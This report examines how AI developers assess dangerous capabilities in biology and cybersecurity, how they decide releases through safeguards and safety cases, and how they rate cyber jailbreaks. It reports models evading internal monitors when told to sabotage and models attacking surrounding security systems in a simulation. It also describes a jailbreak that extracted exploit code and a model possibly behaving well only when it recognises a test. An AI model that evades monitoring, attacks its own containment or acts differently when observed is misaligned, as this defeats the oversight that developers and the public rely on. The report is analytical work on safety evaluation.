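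Anthropic was less cautious about Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time. Sonnet 4 scored 55 per cent and 63.5 per cent on the virology tasks, in the middle zone where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was below the rule-in bar and left it at ASL-2. Other evidence supported this decision, including a ratio of only 1.70 in the uplift trial and red-teamers' view that Sonnet 4 was much like the previous model. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. On the virology tasks, at least, Anthropic seems to have asked whether the ability was present when it should have asked whether it could rule the ability out.

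### Why Anthropic acted before it was sure

The test results were only part of the reason Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections whether or not they had proved necessary. It wanted to have them ready before a model needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. Some outside testers then reported that Opus 4 behaved differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic was still determining whether ASL-3 was necessary when it released the model, and said it might return to ASL-2 if it found that ASL-3 was not needed.

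The narrow scope of the safeguards made this precaution easier to accept. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block a small range of information related to biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around them. To make the weights harder to steal, it limited how much data could leave its secure systems, since the weights are a very large file. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate work and use extra computing power, but most customers would rarely notice them.

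Anthropic did rule out the next level, ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. Part of the evidence was that Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of unusual biology questions, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.41. Its score rose to 0.81 when testers took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right, but for the virology tasks it gave credit for the best of five attempts. Both choices are defensible, but the scoring method can change the result considerably.

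Comparing a model with its predecessor is weak evidence because a company's models could cross the threshold through a series of small improvements, without any single comparison looking alarming. Anthropic recognised this and did not treat the biology questions as strong grounds for ruling out ASL-4.

### ChatGPT agent and a precaution that became permanent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because of this rating, OpenAI applied the safeguards that its policy requires for High capability.

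According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ChatGPT Agent performed much like o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on tests of dangerous capabilities. The more important change, according to the post, was in OpenAI's justification for the release, which for the first time depended on the company's safeguards working and not just on the model being too weak to cause severe harm.

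OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating and explanation. In September 2026 it was still treating GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution. Astra passed three of the four indicative thresholds, two of them on tests that may be too easy. It missed the fourth, scoring 45 per cent on a test of fixing errors in published laboratory procedures, compared with 54 per cent for experts. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit research group, Astra got the highest score the group had seen on one virology test but did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on another biology test.

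Fourteen months after the ChatGPT agent decision, OpenAI had still not established whether its models could give novices this help. A precaution like this is hard to reverse because the ability becomes harder to rule out with each new model. That does little harm to safety, but outsiders can now learn little from the High rating about how dangerous a particular model is.

The open question in biology is therefore now whether a model reaches the Critical threshold, which concerns help for experts and fully automated work. OpenAI ruled this out for Astra because the model scored below the indicative thresholds on all four current tests. Its closest score was 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI admits that most of these test thresholds are difficult to set, and it set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It was also retiring an older test, partly because a label in the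 test environment had let some versions of the model work out how many answers were correct.

### How OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold and released the model two days later.

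In response to the August announcement, and before the finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, strengthened protection around the weights and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Monitors read the model's written reasoning and can alert staff to interrupt the model. The company treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to restrict its own staff as well as future customers.

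Some of the evidence for the rating came from automated tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the model had learned about some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

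Other tests showed large gains as well:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking out of software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, long offensive tasks, average success | 27% | 59% |

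A large improvement does not by itself show that a model has reached a fixed threshold. The most direct evidence came from the expert-led assessments. Astra exploited the hardened browser and, within 12 hours, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

Irregular, which ran the last two tests in the table, reported more modest results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Most of the Medium and Hard challenges on FrontierCyber remained unsolved, and neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

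These findings are compatible with OpenAI's, because one success shows that a model can do something even if it fails in other tests with different tools or time limits. In OpenAI's assessments, Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself and work for more than a day. But the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has published detailed results for only two. OpenAI was probably right to apply the rating anyway, since requiring many successful break-ins first would have meant waiting while the danger grew.

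### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute added stronger evidence three months after Astra's release. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest the institute has built. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier exercise on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

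GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, compromised the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

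Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all twelve. But this applies only to Zero Energy. Twelve runs on one network are much weaker evidence about other networks than one run on each of twelve networks would be.

The conditions also favoured the model. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was trying to stop it, and a setup mistake gave it a head start. The result is therefore an estimate of what the model can do without these protections, not of what an ordinary customer could do with it. The head start also makes it harder to tell whether the model could have completed the attack from the beginning.

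Even so, the test filled a gap in OpenAI's own case, which had rested mostly on exploits for unknown flaws. Zero Energy came much closer to testing the other route to a Critical rating, a complete attack on a hardened target. The institute thinks the result supports that rating for both models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

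### What the Critical rating changed

The rating delayed Astra's release but did not prevent it. After the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back larger runs for longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in mid-August that these included its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, and announced the Critical finding four days later.

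OpenAI relied on several layers of protection for the release. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate systems check conversations for misuse, and accounts that seem risky get a model that refuses more. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring for unauthorised actions to most outside use of the model.

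What a customer can get from Astra now depends heavily on their level of access. With the default settings, it completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that required a working demonstration of a software flaw, compared with 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. OpenAI first gave advanced access to a small group of testers and planned to widen it later, accepting that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

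The decision to release the model thus depended on how well the safeguards worked, which is also difficult to measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. The evidence is more encouraging when the model has no such instructions. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI built that simulation after the incident, so it covers a kind of failure the company already knew to look for.

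### When tests can no longer rule anything out

Rule-out tests stop being useful once models regularly pass them. Anthropic reached this point in 2025 with a programming task in which a model removes near-duplicate lines from a file. The threshold was success in 20 per cent of trials. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or 33 per cent, and Anthropic stopped using the task to rule out the capability. OpenAI has since retired both tests it used to identify High capability in cybersecurity. In biology, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most of the published multiple-choice tests had quickly become too easy.

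METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-based tasks, and the best public models have reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set.

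Testing models on long tasks takes many hours of human work, because people also have to do the tasks to show how long they take. If three people each attempted 50 tasks of 27 hours, they would need 4,050 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person. If the trend continued for another 15 months, models would be completing tasks of more than 400 hours, and the same exercise would take over 30 years of work. Developers could use fewer tasks or fewer people, but their estimates would be less certain. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4 could not replace a junior researcher already included a survey of its own staff, who all agreed that it could not.

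### Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and first applied it to Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of that model's system card, explains that the new version gives less weight to whether a model has crossed a threshold and more to an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models, and it must discuss how any "significantly more capable" new model affects the previous report.

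Such a change is attractive partly because it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it wrote that tests for dangerous capabilities are inherently challenging and that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. A yes-or-no answer also hides useful information. Opus 4 came close to the limit in the uplift trial and Sonnet 4 did not, yet a policy based only on whether a model had demonstrably crossed the threshold would have treated them alike. Ziosi and colleagues also criticized capability thresholds for leaving out the strength of safeguards and the likely attackers, which an overall assessment can include.

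The main objection to an overall assessment is that it is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can see that 2.53 is below a limit of 2.8 and ask why the company chose that limit. Showing that a company has broken a promise to weigh the evidence sensibly is much harder, particularly when a competitor has just released a similar model. "Significantly more capable" is also as vague as "significant uplift", which companies have failed to agree on. And a duty to discuss a new model is weaker than the duty to add specified safeguards that Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4 triggered under the old policy.

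*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a related concern about the earlier policy, stressing that such plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish a safety framework, but each company still writes its own and can revise it. Version 3.0 may well describe the risks more accurately than a set of thresholds would, but whether it restrains the company as much depends on who reads the Risk Reports and what those readers can do in response.

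### Safety cases

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous needs another way to show that a release is safe. One option is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

For the hacking model, the main claim might be that releasing it to the public will not raise the damage from cybercrime above the company's limit. The company could support this with four narrower claims:

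- The model refuses most harmful requests, as shown by jailbreak tests.
- Monitors catch most of the harmful answers that it still gives, as shown by trials with known attacks.
- Staff can ban persistent attackers before they get enough help to do serious damage, as shown by response times in practice.
- Thieves cannot copy the weights, as shown by an independent security audit.

The first three claims support one another, because a monitor can catch what the model fails to refuse. The fourth has to hold regardless of the others, since someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals and run the model out of reach of the monitors and staff. A safety case makes clear that excellent refusals cannot make up for poor security, as they could in an average of four scores.

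It also exposes assumptions. Suppose the model refuses 91.5 per cent of harmful requests and the monitor catches 90 per cent of the rest. If the two fail independently, 0.85 per cent of requests get through. If the prompts that fool the model also fool the monitor, the figure could be as high as 8.5 per cent. A reviewer would therefore ask for evidence that the failures are independent. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Even at 0.85 per cent per request, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the case would depend heavily on how quickly staff could ban attackers.

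OpenAI made its decision on Astra in a similar way. The company wrote an internal report describing two main dangers, misuse by criminals and unauthorised action by the model, and the safeguards against each. Based on this report, its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public has seen only a summary, because the full report contains information that could help attackers.

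The people who write a safety case usually want the release approved. They can choose favourable evidence, and a long, well-organised argument may persuade readers even if it omits an important danger. Independent review is the usual remedy. Anthropic (2025) tried this in a pilot report on the risk that Opus 4 would sabotage people's work or otherwise act against their intentions with catastrophic results. METR and an internal team responsible for stress-testing the company's safety arguments reviewed the report, and Anthropic published both reviews. But the company's policy did not require such a report for Opus 4, and the company finished it in October 2025, five months after releasing the model, so the reviews could not have delayed the release.

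## Shanghai AI Laboratory's analysis of setting, actor and capability

Ziosi and colleagues objected to capability thresholds partly because they leave out attackers and defences. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a framework that tries to include both. It judges each risk by three criteria together: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied the framework to 18 models.

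### The three criteria applied to cyberattacks

The deployment environment is the setting where a model carries out a task, including the tools and information it can use. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen.

The threat source is whoever or whatever turns that ability into harm. The framework's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists one for each of four kinds of risk. For misuse, it is a malicious outsider; for accidents, human error or a misjudgement by the model; for loss of control, the model's own tendency to undermine control; and for systemic risks, a poor fit between the technology and society's institutions.

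The lab takes cyberattacks through all three criteria, first in general and then for a capture-the-flag test:

| Criterion | Cyberattacks in general | The capture-the-flag test |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Hidden criminal servers, a network of hijacked computers, or a state's isolated machines with a private stock of unknown flaws | An isolated Linux system with hacking tools and unrestricted internet access |
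| Threat source | Criminals automating cheap attacks, experts breaking into hardened targets, or state-backed groups running large campaigns | An attacker with some knowledge who wants to exploit known flaws |
| Enabling capability | Security knowledge, along with general skills such as coding, reasoning and using tools | The same |

The environment in this analysis is the attacker's. The first row would be the same whether a criminal with a hidden server ran a downloaded model on it or logged in to a company's service from it. The cyber analysis therefore provides little information about the deployment context that matters for a release decision, which is who can use the model and under which safeguards.

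In loss-of-control risks, the threat source and the capability are both properties of the model, so a model that behaved well only because it recognised a test could make both look less worrying at once.

### How the lab sets its yellow and red lines

A red line marks an outcome that the lab considers intolerable. A yellow line describes a concrete scenario that could contribute to such an outcome, and serves as an early warning. Analysts use the three criteria to work out which combinations of setting, actor and capability would make the scenario possible. For example, if the red line is an attack that blacks out a region, the yellow line might be a model that lets a moderately skilled criminal with rented servers break into a grid operator's network.

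The lines divide models into three zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine deployment with continuous monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

Each scenario works like an all-of rule, since the attack fails if the setting, the attacker or the ability is missing. But placing a model in a zone is a matter of judgement. The lab's only formula covers capability:

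capability score = ½ × average on general tests + ½ × average on specialised tests

Before averaging, the lab rescales each test so that the weakest model in the study gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. This ranks the models but cannot show whether any of them has crossed a fixed threshold. On GAIA, a test of practical tasks such as web research, scores ranged from 4.9 to 61.2 per cent. GPT-4o scored 34.6, which becomes 0.53 after rescaling. If the study had included a model with a perfect score, GPT-4o's figure would have been 0.31 with no change in its ability. Averaging also lets a high score on one test offset a low score on another, so a model that is strong in mathematics but weak in hacking can match one that specialises in hacking.

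The zones are also partly circular. Deployment helps determine a model's risk, but the zone then determines how the developer should deploy the model. This works for an unreleased model but fails for one whose weights are already public, because the developer can no longer move it to controlled deployment. Thirteen of the 18 models in the study already had public weights.

### Results from July 2025

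The models came from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The lab assessed them in seven risk areas:

| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
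| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone |

No model crossed a red line. However, newer models had gradually lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

The lab did not assign collusion a zone because it considers collusion a systemic risk, which nobody can assess from a model's capability alone. This is consistent with the framework, but suggests that the ratings in the other six areas rest mainly on capability.

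The capture-the-flag test supports this reading. Every model worked in the same kind of isolated system, and the lab assumed the same attacker throughout. The model operated the computer itself, so the test did not measure how much it would help a real person with some knowledge of hacking. The lab ran most of the downloadable models on its own machines and reached the others through their providers' services. The two groups contained different models, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of access from that of ability.

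### The February 2026 update

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the study under the same title, with 13 newer models and new tests in five of the seven areas. For cyberattacks they used an expanded version of PACEbench, a set of 32 practice environments. It varies the target, from a single vulnerable machine to a website behind a firewall. Each model had five attempts at each challenge. These are the results for five of the ten models with published scores:

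| Model | One vulnerable machine | Several machines at once | Machines reached one through another | Behind a firewall | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 13% | 33% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 37% | 7% | 33% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 16% | 7% | 0% | 16.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 35% | 5% | 0% | 33% | 15.3% |
| Grok-4 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse when it had to pick out the vulnerable machines in a network, and worse still when it had to break into one to reach the next. Liu and colleagues conclude that success against a single target poorly predicts success in realistic conditions. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the setting may not account for the whole drop. Even so, an assessor who looked only at single-target results would overestimate what these models could do to a real company.

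The firewall results are unreliable. The table shows one success in three challenges for each of three models, but the text says that no model succeeded. The totals are weighted averages, and the disputed success accounts for more than two-fifths of MiniMax-M2.1's total. It puts MiniMax-M2.1 almost level with Gemini 3 Pro, which is much better at attacking undefended machines.

No model completed a full attack across two linked networks. That finding was out of date about two months later, when Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's easier network exercise.

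The update also tested ways to make the setting safer. In one exercise, a model attacked a system and a second copy repaired the flaws it found. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* reports that the rate of successful defence reached about 90 per cent after several rounds. Persuasion remained a greater concern because models shifted opinions in the intended direction in 82.2 to 98.8 per cent of cases. Training models to resist persuasion cut the shift in their opinions by up to 62 per cent.

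Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that the organisation's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### The same model as a service and as a download

The strongest argument for considering context is that the same model can pose very different risks depending on how its developer releases it. In August 2026, the Chinese AI company Z.ai had to decide how to release GLM-5.3. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench.

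Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

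A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use or withdraw it. UK AISI, the British institute that ran the network tests, explains that the developer also can no longer control access or improve the safeguards, and that users can remove the safeguards that came with the model.

Invented figures show how much this could matter for the hacking model in the earlier example. Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers try to use the model in a year, and 5 per cent of those who get its full help succeed. The company's limit is five successful attacks a year. It expects its vetting to stop 90 per cent of the attackers and its monitoring to stop 80 per cent of the rest.

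| Release | Attackers who get full help | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored service, as the company forecasts | 20 | 1 |
| Monitored service, if vetting stops 60% and monitoring 50% | 200 | 10 |
| Downloadable weights | 1,000 | 50 |

The service is forecast to stay well within the limit, and the download to exceed it tenfold. A rule based only on capability would have to treat the two alike, so it would either forbid a fairly safe service or allow a dangerous download.

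The download figure includes every attack that involves the model, but some attackers would otherwise use a different one. If an equally capable model were already available to download, publishing another might add few attacks. Downloadable models also help defenders. Hugging Face told reporters that when it was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, the previous version.

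### How well assessors can measure context

An assessor can check some parts of the context directly, such as whether the weights are public, which tools the model can use and whether customers must register, just as EU officials can count business users. The strength of the safeguards is harder to establish, and the number of attackers is mostly guesswork.

Many capability tests deliberately remove context. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. But the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, while the public versions have them on, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3's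 safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable model that refuses.

Testers can measure at least part of this effect by giving one model the same tasks under different conditions of access. OpenAI did this by comparing Astra's default settings with its programme for approved defenders. Because the model was the same, the large gap between the results reflects the context. The comparison does not show how the default version would hold up against someone skilled at getting around refusals.

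Even an accurate measurement can go out of date. If the company in the example faces a 5 per cent chance that thieves copy the weights at the start of the year, the expected number of attacks rises from 1 to 3.45 (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50). Most of that total comes from the possible theft, which puts the model in a context the company never chose. A planned change is easier to handle. When GLM-5.3 came out, access was limited to security partners, but it was due to become downloadable two weeks later, so it made sense to rate it as a downloadable model from the start.

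### Whether context should count as a full criterion

Making context a full criterion gives developers a reason to invest in safeguards, because better safeguards would let them release more capable models. It also lets regulators treat downloads and services differently. China may be moving in this direction, as Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* reports that the government may introduce a "tiered governance" system for downloadable models. The government has been permissive so far, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that officials did not see the open distribution of Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

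The main objection is that developers would be assessing their own safeguards. A company can measure capability before release, but it has to forecast how well its safeguards will work against attackers it has not yet faced, and a favourable forecast lets it launch. In the example, vetting and monitoring were both moderately weaker than the company expected, and because the two errors multiplied, there were ten times as many attacks as it had forecast. The same problem affects any company's judgement of the risk left after safeguards.

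Outside checks are not yet strong enough to correct this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) calls the validity of companies' risk evaluations weak and external reviews "far from independent". *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a post about Concordia AI's monitoring platform, also notes that developers' assessments of their own models lack independent verification.

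The objection is much weaker for models with downloadable weights. An assessor can realistically assume that users will remove every safeguard, and so needs no forecast from the developer. Optimistic forecasts are a danger for hosted services, where a developer wants its protections counted as lowering the risk. Regulators could count only protections that outsiders have tried to break, and judge whether the weights are secure enough by what the model could do without any protection.

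## The scale for rating cyber jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards, expose almost nothing of value, while others give access to most of a model's hacking abilities. A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak therefore has to judge how serious it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about one such report, and Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks soon afterwards.

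### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

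The government learned of the researchers' report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that the company complied but disagreed, calling the finding only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The government lifted the controls on 30 June after weeks of negotiation, according to CyberScoop. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

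*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that Anthropic stressed how narrow the jailbreak was and said it had received only "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. Both descriptions could be true, but neither shows how much damage an attacker could do with the jailbreak.

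Anthropic then tested whether attackers would have gained anything from the jailbreak. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the jailbreak added little if the other models had no more help finding the vulnerabilities than Fable 5 did, but the announcement does not address that. The tests also came too late to inform the order. Anthropic pointed out that there was no agreed standard for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first or for governments to decide when to act.

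### The four axes

In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What assessors judge | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 if it takes the attacker no further | 4 if the output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused |
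| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full score if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

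Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability affect how likely an attack is and how soon it could happen. The scale has no axis for deployment context or severity, although the top score for capability gain requires severe consequences.

Capability gain depends on how much hacking skill the output replaces, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that produces exploits that would impress a professional hacker, but works only for someone very good at prompting, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If most of the answers are wrong and only an expert can pick out the ones that work, the attacker still needs the skill that the model was supposed to supply.

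A jailbreak could score 0 for discoverability whether a trusted researcher spent months finding it or found it in an afternoon and kept it confidential. But other people are much more likely to rediscover the one that took an afternoon. Assessors would do better to score how hard a jailbreak is to find separately from how many people already know it.

### From four scores to one level

Assessors start with capability gain. If it is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak informational (CJS-0). Otherwise they add the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

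*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

Capability gain is therefore a gate as well as part of the sum. Without the gate, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still score well for being famous and easy to use. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring method of a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a weighted sum:

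score = 10 × (0.25 × breadth across vendors + 0.15 × breadth across models + 0.30 × flexibility across subjects + 0.30 × danger of the output)

If each input runs from 0 to 1, a jailbreak that gets 0 for danger and 1 for everything else scores 7 out of 10.

Assessors may use their judgement to raise the provisional level but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced something alarming in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Or it may be much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks. The scale needs the first reason because a jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, however important that vulnerability is.

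The rule against lowering a level is useful because a developer usually wants a low rating. But a developer can still get one by scoring the axes too leniently, especially capability gain, where a zero makes the whole rating CJS-0. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, other models could produce the same results, so capability gain would probably have been zero, and the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks would have been rated CJS-0. That rating may well be right, but Anthropic produced both the scale and the tests while its own products were at stake.

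### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Log4Shell is a flaw in some versions of Log4j, widely used software from the Apache Software Foundation. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* explains that it lets attackers run virtually any code on an affected system, and that an estimated 10 per cent of all digital assets were vulnerable.

Anthropic imagines somebody using a jailbreak to make a model find this flaw. Two versions of the example are set in December 2021, when no other tool can find it, so the jailbreak gets a more serious rating. In another version, somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, which every scanner now detects. The model has done essentially the same thing, but the capability gain and the level are both zero.

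Invented scores show how much the gate matters here. Suppose the jailbreak technique was hard to find in 2021 but has since spread online:

| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | 8 | 7 |
| Result | The level for a total of 8 | CJS-0, because of the gate |

Judged by the sums alone, the jailbreak would look almost as serious today as in 2021, because the technique's wider spread nearly offsets its lower value.

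A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell rates CJS-0 because it gives attackers nothing they did not already have, even though the flaw is severe and they are very likely to exploit it. Log4Shell has the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* records that in February 2024, more than two years after Log4Shell became public, EPSS put that chance at 97.6 per cent, higher than for 99.998 per cent of published flaws.

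A moving baseline is hard to avoid. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a capability considered advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice. A scale that ignored this would eventually give high ratings to routine work. But with a moving baseline, a jailbreak's rating can drop several levels without anyone fixing the jailbreak. The rating can also rise if the same technique works on the developer's next, more capable model. A rating therefore means little without the date and the model's name.

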